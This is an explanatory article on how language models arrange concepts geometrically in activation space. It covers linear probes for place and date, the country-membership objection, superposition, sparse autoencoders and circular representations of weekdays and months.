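# The geometric structure of concept representations in language models

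## Activations, directions and probes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For every word it processes, it computes long lists of numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers can be the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. The geometric structure of concept representations is the arrangement of these points, including which concepts lie close together, which fall along a line or a curve, and which differences between concepts run parallel. Studying this structure is part of interpretability research, which tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs.

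Language models represent some concepts in arrangements that look familiar. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) read approximate latitudes and longitudes out of Meta's Llama-2 models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order on a circle. Researchers disagree about what such shapes mean, and following the disagreement requires a few terms.

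### From token to activation

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, attention, carries information from one token's vector to another's; the other part works on each token separately. After twenty layers, the vector is the starting vector plus everything those layers have added. This running total for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector matches, the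 more likely that token is to come next.

Attention brings in context, so the activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. When a name spans several tokens, as in "Lake of the Ozarks", researchers usually take the activation at the last token, because attention can bring in the rest of the name by that point.

Activations have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space and adjusted every layer to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space rather than trying to interpret single coordinates.

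### Distance, angle and direction

To find the distance between two points, researchers subtract one from the other coordinate by coordinate, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They usually describe the angle between two vectors by its cosine. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A direction is a vector whose length doesn't matter. The dot product of an activation with a vector of length 1 in that direction is how far the activation extends along it.

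In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 (one over the square root of the number of dimensions), whereas two random arrows on a page can meet at any angle. A cosine of 0.3, or about 73 degrees, looks like a wide gap on a page, but in 4,096 dimensions it would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

The angle between two concept directions also depends on how the analyst chooses to measure it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the vectors that the model compares when it picks the next word. Suppose two concepts have word-side directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Skewing the space so that the first stays fixed and the second moves to (1, 1) reduces the angle to 45 degrees. A compensating change to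 the activations keeps every next-word probability the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot favour either version. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles so that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular, though many measures satisfy this rule.

### Word embeddings and the king and queen example

The best-known example of a meaningful direction is older than today's language models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". In an invented two-dimensional example, let "man" be (1, 1), "woman" (1, 4), "king" (6, 2) and "queen" (6, 5). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 3), and adding it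 to "king" gives (6, 5), the vector for "queen". The four points form a parallelogram, and the shared step is a direction for gender.

Real vectors fit this arithmetic only approximately. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested it on nearly 20,000 analogy questions and counted an answer as right only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. In a comparison at 640 dimensions, their skip-gram method correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. They also excluded the words in the question from the possible answers, which matters because king − man + woman can land nearer to "king" than to "queen". Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Concepts* that several papers have found the parallelogram of man, woman, king and queen to be inaccurate.

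These vectors are static word embeddings, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. The skip-gram method learns them by going through a large body of text and adjusting each word's vector to better predict the words within a few places on either side. The vectors therefore depend on co-occurrence, or how often two words appear close together compared with chance. Suppose "January" and "February" each make up one word in a thousand. If words were placed at random, a pair drawn from the same short stretch of text would be "January" and then "February" once in a million draws. If the actual rate is five in a million, the pair occurs five times as often as it would by chance. The natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.6, is the usual measure of association.

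Such scores for every pair of words would form a huge table, with a row and a column for each word. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that static embeddings amount to a compressed copy of a very similar table, which keeps its strongest patterns and drops the rest. The table also has regularities. For example, January and February co-occur about as often as November and December do. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) cites this regularity to explain why models place the months on a circle.

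### Principal components

Researchers can't directly view a cloud of points in thousands of dimensions, so they need a way to flatten it. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In a cloud shaped like a flattened cigar, the first component runs along the length and the second across the width. Plotting the points along the first two components preserves as much of their spread as any two-dimensional projection can.

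The direction in which activations vary most may not be the most interesting one. Li and colleagues found that the first principal component of the earliest activations in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, mainly tracked word length. A plot can also miss a pattern that accounts for little of the total variation, even if the model represents that pattern cleanly.

### Linear probes and R²

Principal components come from the activations alone. A linear probe starts from something the researcher already knows, such as the latitudes of cities, and searches the activations for it. The probe is a formula that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Suppose activations had only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and that fitting the formula to a list of cities gave

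predicted latitude = 10a₁ + 20a₂ − 5.

If the activation for Paris is (3.1, 1.0), the prediction is 46 degrees. The true value is 49.

Such a formula proves nothing on the cities that the researcher used to fit it. A probe on Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each quantity it predicts, and with a few hundred cities it could hit every latitude exactly even if the activations were noise. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W to make

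‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. Here A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates; the first term is the squared error, and the second charges a price for large weights. More important, they scored the probe on places that it had not met in fitting. For three held-out cities in the toy example, the scoring might go like this:

| Held-out city | True latitude | Probe's prediction | Guess at the mean |
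|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 49 | 46 | 32 |
| Madrid | 40 | 42 | 32 |
| Lagos | 7 | 12 | 32 |

The probe's squared errors add up to 9 + 4 + 25 = 38. Guessing the mean latitude each time, without using the activations, would give 289 + 64 + 625 = 978. R² is one minus the ratio of the first sum to the second, here 0.96, and it measures the share of the variation in latitude that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) notes that a probe can also score below 0 if its predictions are worse than the mean.

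A high R² on held-out items shows that a linear formula can compute latitude from the activations. It does not show that the model uses latitude, a limit that Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. An intervention that moves the activation along a chosen direction or curve is called steering.

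### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes find one property at a time, and only properties that somebody thought to look for. A more ambitious idea is that the whole activation breaks down into parts. Researchers call a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is a weekday", a feature. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature is one direction in activation space and that an activation is a sparse sum of such directions:

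x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the text. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero. For example, the activation for "Paris" might have high strengths for "city" and "French" and zero for "legal term". The hypothesis has some theoretical appeal because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can detect a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

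Engels and colleagues agree that an activation is a sum of concept representations, but not that each one must be one-dimensional, because representing the weekdays as a circle takes at least two dimensions. Modell likewise treats a continuous concept such as time as a representation manifold, which is a low-dimensional curve or surface that can bend through many dimensions of the activation space. These manifolds still add to the representations of other concepts.

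A model presumably needs far more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

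Packing features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at about a third of full strength. The network can tolerate this noise if features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

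If activations really are sparse sums, it should be possible to recover the parts without knowing them in advance. That is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of coefficients c, one for each dictionary vector, and sets any negative ones to zero. A decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its coefficient and adds up the results to give a copy, x̂. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this loss small:

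loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger α leaves fewer nonzero coefficients but increases the reconstruction error.

To find out what a dictionary vector stands for, researchers read the passages in which its coefficient is high. Cunningham and colleagues examined one vector that responded mostly to apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token.

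The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reward finding the features that the model has. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats whether an SAE finds them as a separate question and reviews an experiment that shows why. Researchers generated artificial data from 128 known features, so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. A common type of SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 dictionary vectors at a time, and 23.4% when it could use 50.

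### Four accounts of the geometry

Researchers have explained the maps, lines, circles and parallelograms in four ways, which are not mutually exclusive. The most ambitious explanation is that the model has learned a representation of the world from text, or at least what Gurnee and Tegmark call the basic ingredients of a "world model", a term whose meaning is disputed. Engels and colleagues argue that the shapes are units of computation, which the model uses to work out, for example, what day it will be in five days. Karkada and colleagues attribute the shapes to word statistics, and static embeddings that learn only from co-occurrence show them too. The skeptical explanation is that some of the shapes are artifacts of the probe, projection or autoencoder used to analyze the activations.

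## The evidence for internal maps and timelines

The case that language models hold a map of the world and a timeline of history starts with experiments Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2023. Earlier researchers had recovered rough locations from word statistics, usually for a few hundred well-known cities. Gurnee and Tegmark used tens of thousands of names and much larger models, and tried to reconstruct the map from the models themselves.

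### Six lists of names

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" uses three lists of places and three of people, works and events with dates. The world list has the latitude and longitude of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. It excludes places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model's training data might not mention them. The United States list has 29,997 entries, including counties, colleges and zip codes, and the New York City list has 19,838, including schools, churches and bridges. The time lists cover 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. The probe has to predict the year of death for each figure, the release date for each work and the publication date for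 each headline.

About a quarter of the world place names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would then get the location from the word "Iowa", so Gurnee and Tegmark reworded such names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". They also put all of an artist's works in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe trained on the dates of some Queen songs could not use them to predict the dates of others.

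They ran every name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and through six smaller models called Pythia, with 160 million to 6.9 billion. After each layer they saved the activation at the last token of the name. They then fitted a separate ridge regression for each model, layer and list. The weights that minimise the ridge loss have an exact formula:

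W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The symbols mean the same as in the ridge loss given earlier, with Y holding dates for the timelines. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chosen λ is the value that best predicted the training examples when each was left out of the fit in turn.

### How accurately the probes read place and date

The probes gave these R² values on held-out names, using activations from 60% of the way through each model:

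| List | Llama-2-7B, linear probe | Llama-2-70B, linear probe | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² near 0.9 on a world map still allows large errors. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the Llama-2-7B probes and got almost the same scores. The median error was about 760 kilometres for most of the test places, roughly the distance from London to Zurich, and 95 years for historical figures.

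Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. The Llama-2 models also did far better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Accuracy was lowest on the New York list, as they had expected, since few people write about an individual school or housing block. The 70-billion-parameter model also had its largest relative lead there, and they suggest that big enough models could learn detailed layouts of single cities.

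The nonlinear probe in the table is a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Unlike a linear probe, it could fit latitude even if latitude followed a curve in activation space. It never scored more than 0.02 higher than the linear probe on any list or model, and on some lists it scored lower. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linearformula can decode.

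That result has not held everywhere. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones on two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They also used a different set-up, averaging the activations of all the tokens in a prompt about a city's latitude and longitude, and training some probes to minimise distance over the globe, so that 180° east and 180° west counted as the same place. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could recover the coordinates of points of interest, but a nonlinear one was more accurate. When the task was to predict the distance between two points from their activations, the linear probe reached an R² of only 0.20. That low score is weak evidence about the coordinates themselves, because distance depends on squared differences, and no linear formula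 could compute it even from perfect coordinates.

Asking Llama-2 for the latitude and longitude of a place made little or no difference to the probes' accuracy, which suggests that the model retrieves the location whether or not it is asked to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, and writing the name in capitals also lowered it. For headlines, accuracy improved when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop and used the activation at that token. They think the model uses full stops to store a summary of the sentence.

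Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the largest few principal components of the activations, to limit how much a probe could memorize. This cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As the researchers added components, the probes put names in the right order well before they could predict the actual coordinates or dates. The researchers infer that space and time account for enough of the variation in the activations to show up in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its other weights to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and years.

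Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, went further and fitted no weights. They worked with commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. To get an axis for latitude, they took two pairs of places from opposite ends of the range, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added the differences. They then ranked other places by the cosine between their vectors and this axis. With Google's text-embedding-004, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80. Scores on a longitude axis made the same way correlated with true longitude at 0.94. Two pairs of examples leave almost nothing to memorize, so memorization can't explain these correlations. Some places were still badly misplaced, such as the Statue of Liberty, which landed far from New York, perhaps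 because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

### The country-membership objection

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise a more serious worry. Suppose a model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, all perpendicular and with no geographical order among them. A linear probe could still produce a good map by giving each direction the right weight:

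latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) − 25 × (in Australia) + …

If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe would put every French place in the middle of France. The probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz ignored the activations and predicted each place's coordinates from the average for its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96, higher than any Llama-2 model achieved. The high scores on the world list therefore don't show whether the models encode a map or only a list of countries, and the same could be true of states in the US list.

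The way to test for this is to hide a whole country from the probe. If the fitting data contain no French places, the probe has no way of learning what weight to give "in France", and a model that had only country features would leave it with no idea where to put Paris. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for each country in turn, and for each state, borough, century, decade and year in the other lists. They scored the results by proximity error. For Paris, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Paris than the predicted position of Paris is. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. These are the averages for Llama-2-70B:

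| List | Block hidden | Error with block in the fitting data | Error with block hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Hiding a country more than doubled the error, to 0.164, which is still far below 0.5. But 0.5 is a lenient standard. If places formed a round, bell-shaped cloud on the map, a probe that put every hidden place at the centre would score about 0.28. The world error is also below 0.28, but the New York error is not.

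In plots of the predictions, the probes tended to put a hidden country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has learned relative positions and that the probe memorizes how to convert them to latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of membership features would produce much the same pattern. If the model has a direction for "in Europe" as well as one for "in France", the probe can use places in Spain and Germany to learn roughly where Europe is, and then put Paris there.

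Hiding a whole continent removes that help. When Barenholtz hid each of five continents in turn, the probes failed for both models tested, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. R² fell below zero, meaning the probes did worse than guessing the average.

This failure counts against a single pair of latitude and longitude directions that cover the globe, but not against every kind of map. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured that models store position as a mesh, in which each place is a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods. A probe trained without African places would have no weights for the African reference points, so it would fail in Africa whether the model had a mesh or only country features.

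The order of places within each country is a better test of whether the model represents position or only country membership, because membership alone gives no order inside a country. The standard Llama-2-7B probe recovered a little of this order. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country alone, and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe's correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2-7B therefore carries information about position that is finer than country membership, though the first probe made poor use of it. The model might still have got this information from regional vocabulary, since static embeddings recover part of the layout from the same names.

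The timelines appear more robust in the table above, where hiding a century barely changed the error, but the probe could use the centuries on either side to fill the gap. Barenholtz ran a harder test, dividing the historical figures into five blocks by year of death and hiding one block at a time. R² for Llama-2-7B dropped from 0.78 to 0.19. Even without hidden blocks, the predicted order of deaths within a century was close to random, with a correlation of 0.12, about what one would expect when the typical error is nearly a century.

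Feuerstein and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method and different texts. Their time axes ordered news coverage well between the dates that defined the axis, but not reliably before or after them. They conclude that such an axis mostly reflects the changing subjects of a period and is not a universal direction for time.

A model might also have one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes, and the probe could add them up. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of entity at a time out of the probe's training data. For world places in Llama-2-70B, proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures it stayed at 0.149. It rose much more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The predictions for these still kept roughly the right order, so the predicted dates for the held-out type seem to have been off as a group. Songs,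 films and books are spread differently over the decades, which would produce that kind of error.

A direction that works for both cities and lakes may not work for every kind of spatial problem. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to compass directions, ranges of coordinates and relations between objects. These made up 3–5% of the features found, and only 12–18% of them overlapped between task families.

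### Neurons and interventions

To test whether Llama-2 itself uses the directions that researchers can read out of its activations, Gurnee and Tegmark looked at individual neurons, which are units in the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, applies a simple function to the sum, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, back to the activation. The neuron's input weights therefore act as a built-in probe.

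Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed nearly the same way as the fitted probe, and found some that tracked location or date across all the types of entity in a list. The model learned these neurons' weights entirely by predicting the next token, without coordinate labels, so the objection that the probe learned the geography from its labels doesn't apply to them. Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial and temporal features and uses them. However, a neuron that merely separated Europe and Africa from the Americas would also track longitude fairly well, so a high correlation doesn't by itself show that a neuron encodes a smooth coordinate.

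They then intervened on one time neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model a sentence saying that a certain artist's song, film or book "was written in 19", so that it had to predict the decade, and fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. For a famous work of each kind, changing this activation alone changed the predicted decade.

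In another experiment, they set a neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles and recorded where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the ten worst cases were all in descriptions of climate, many of them at the code for a climate type. For another space neuron, half of the ten were the word "Europe", as in sentences about the oldest cities or highest mountains in Europe. These results make sense if the neurons encode location, but knowing only the region would also be enough to predict climate and continent. The worst cases for two time neurons were mostly the titles of albums and singles, which depend on much more than a date.

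Changing a whole activation is a more direct test than changing one neuron. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-Neo to complete a sentence about which country a city is in. Halfway through the model, they shifted the city's activation in small steps so that their probe's reading moved closer to the true coordinates. Accuracy rose by only 0.0018. When they moved the reading away from the true coordinates, accuracy fell almost to zero. They think the model was already performing near its best, so making its location information more accurate couldn't help, but making it less accurate did great harm. However, eighty steps in a harmful direction may also push an activation far outside the range that the later layers can handle, which would ruin the answer whether or not the model was using coordinates.

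Moving a city's activation towards a chosen location avoids this ambiguity, because researchers can predict which wrong answer the move should favour. Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the model uses a map, but not by enough to change the top answer. The scores came from a classifier that the researchers trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own next word would shift in the same way.

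In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) intervened on distances instead of places. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that put a British town a stated number of miles from an unnamed city, then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a matching prompt that said "near". The output moved most towards the "near" version when they replaced activations at the end of the number in the early layers. The effect was larger for distances in the hundreds of miles. They describe the results as preliminary and think the swap mainly disrupted how the model processed the number, so the experiment provides little evidence yet about an internal map.

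Gurnee and Tegmark speak of "basic ingredients of a world model", but they say that a representation of space and time is not in itself a dynamic causal model, which could predict how a change in one thing would affect another. They conjecture that Llama-2 has such a model and that these representations underlie it. They also say that the extent and structure of the representations are unclear.

### Other models and newer ones

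The probing result carries over to many other models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world list through GPT-2, OPT, BERT and several other families. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and R² rose with size. Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more weights. To test whether this explained the rise, they lengthened the activations by repeating them. Accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that larger models do hold more geographical information.

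Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but they became less evenly distributed between countries. Pythia-1B's predictions were poor for places in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Godey and colleagues counted how often each country's name appeared in a sample of Pythia's training text and found that countries mentioned more often tended to have smaller errors, though the link was mild. The population of a place made no difference.

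*The Other Mind* (2025) examined how ten models represent years written as numbers. In the early layers, activations mainly reflected the numerical distance between years. In deeper layers, distance from a reference year also became important. Both patterns remained in the Llama models, whereas in Alibaba's Qwen models the numerical pattern weakened as the other strengthened. A straight timeline may therefore describe some layers of a model better than others.

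Researchers cannot control the geographic information in an ordinary language model's training text. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on seven geometric tasks about the coordinates of 5,075 cities. The coordinates were the same for every task, but different tasks produced different arrangements of the activations. Training on several tasks at once made the arrangements more alike, even between models whose tasks didn't overlap. So the cities' locations alone do not determine the geometry, and models that have to answer many kinds of questions about the cities may be more likely to develop similar arrangements.

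Detailed knowledge of single cities still looks weak in some recent models. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, then compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before extra training, the first two models scored lower than a listing description picked at random, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly higher. This fits the poor New York result for Llama-2, although the models had to turn coordinates into words and could have scored lower just because their writing style differed from that of the listings. Chu and colleagues also probed the models layer by layer and found signs of spatial organization, but only after training them on the listings, so the probes don't show what the original models had learned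 from text alone.

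## Concepts represented as circles and curves

A model can represent latitude along a single direction because latitude runs from low to high. The days of the week repeat, so placing them along a straight line separates at least one pair of consecutive days, while a circle keeps every day next to the days before and after it. Engels and colleagues argue that a model that represents the days on a circle has one two-dimensional feature rather than two features. They had to define this distinction before they could test the claim.

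### When a feature really has several dimensions

Engels and colleagues define a feature as something that assigns a list of numbers to every input it applies to. "Integer value" assigns one number to each integer token, so it is one-dimensional. A two-dimensional feature assigns two numbers, but pairing two unrelated properties, such as how formal a text is and how far north it is set, also produces one. They therefore call a feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways.

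A feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

It is a mixture if the parts never occur together, so that b is exactly zero in some fraction w of cases:

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and the last term covers the remaining cases, which don't overlap with the first. Dog breeds are an example of a mixture. If "Labrador" and "poodle" each have a direction and a passage mentions only one breed, the plane containing both directions consists of two one-dimensional features.

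Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable pair. If knowing that a place is 40° north doesn't help predict how far east it is, the two coordinates are separate features that apply to the same words. On Earth this is only roughly true. At 50° south, for example, nearly all the land is in Patagonia, so a place's latitude nearly determines its longitude.

The two coordinates depend on each other much more strongly when weekdays lie on a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first coordinate is 1, the day must be Monday and the second coordinate must be 0. If the first is 0.62, the second is either 0.78 or −0.78. Rotating the axes changes the numbers but doesn't make the coordinates independent.

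Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned each into a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

I(a; b) is the mutual information, which measures how much one part reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. The minimum is over all rotations, so a feature scores high only if no choice of axes makes its parts independent. Despite its name, a high separability index means the feature is hard to separate. On the perfect weekday circle, with all days equally likely, one coordinate gives at least 1.95 bits of information about the other under any rotation, compared with the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day.

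The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight strip. The vector v and the constant c set the strip's angle and position, and ε sets its width relative to how far the points typically lie from its centre line. If 60% of the dog passages are about Labradors, a strip along the Labrador direction contains at least 60% of the points. With ε at 0.1, the value Engels and colleagues used, a strip can contain at most two of the seven days of the week on a perfect circle, or 29%. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

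Neither index measures whether a feature is circular. Seven tight clusters placed at random on a plane could score nearly as well as seven arranged in a circle, so a good score only means that a feature is worth examining.

With this definition, Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis. An activation is still a sparse sum, but each part can have several dimensions:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

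Each f is now a short list of numbers, and each V is a matrix that maps that list into activation space. For weekdays, f would hold the day's two coordinates on the circle, and V would have two columns that span the circle's plane. Every vector in one feature's subspace must be nearly perpendicular to every vector in another's, but directions within a subspace can be as close together as the concept requires.

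They also proved that the number of such features an activation can hold still grows exponentially with its dimension, but the exponent they can guarantee shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature. If that guarantee is close to the true limit, which they could not establish, models benefit greatly from giving each concept as few dimensions as possible.

### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

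Engels and colleagues explain why a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find circles even though it describes activations in terms of single directions. An SAE with only a few dictionary vectors in the plane of a circle would have to combine several of them to represent most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with a large enough dictionary does better by learning many vectors around the circle and using a few nearby ones for each point. In a test on artificial data, an SAE with ten dictionary vectors spread them around the circle. Ten evenly spaced vectors would be 36 degrees apart, so neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.81, far higher than unrelated directions have.

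One can therefore find candidate shapes by grouping dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity. For each group, Engels and colleagues ran many activations through the SAE, set every coefficient outside the group to zero, and reconstructed the activations from the remaining coefficients. They then plotted the reconstructions along their principal components and computed the two indices.

The researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 by eye. Three of these groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. Layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 dictionary vectors, too many for the same grouping method. The researchers instead linked each vector to its two closest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each set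 of vectors that remained connected as a group. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 groups and again found circles of days and months. These circles also included related words in sensible places, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active. That strength determined the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

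Among the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the indices ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When Engels and colleagues combined the two indices in a different way, months fell to 105th. They found no other clearly irreducible and interesting features in the Mistral groups they inspected, and they don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the method. The search shows that circles exist in these models, but not that multi-dimensional features are common. They also intervened on the circles to test whether the models use them.

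### What "non-linear" means for a circle

An earlier version of the paper started an argument among interpretability researchers over whether such features are non-linear or merely multi-dimensional. Engels and colleagues now agree that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. A linear probe can read either coordinate of a perfect circle exactly. They call the circles non-linear only because the subspace has more than one dimension.

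Representing weekdays as a circle affects what a linear probe can recover. If the probe had to predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, its R² on a perfect circle would be at most 0.66. The number drops from 7 to 1 between Sunday and Monday, but their points on the circle are as close together as those of any other consecutive days. A researcher who tried only this probe would conclude that the model represents weekdays poorly.

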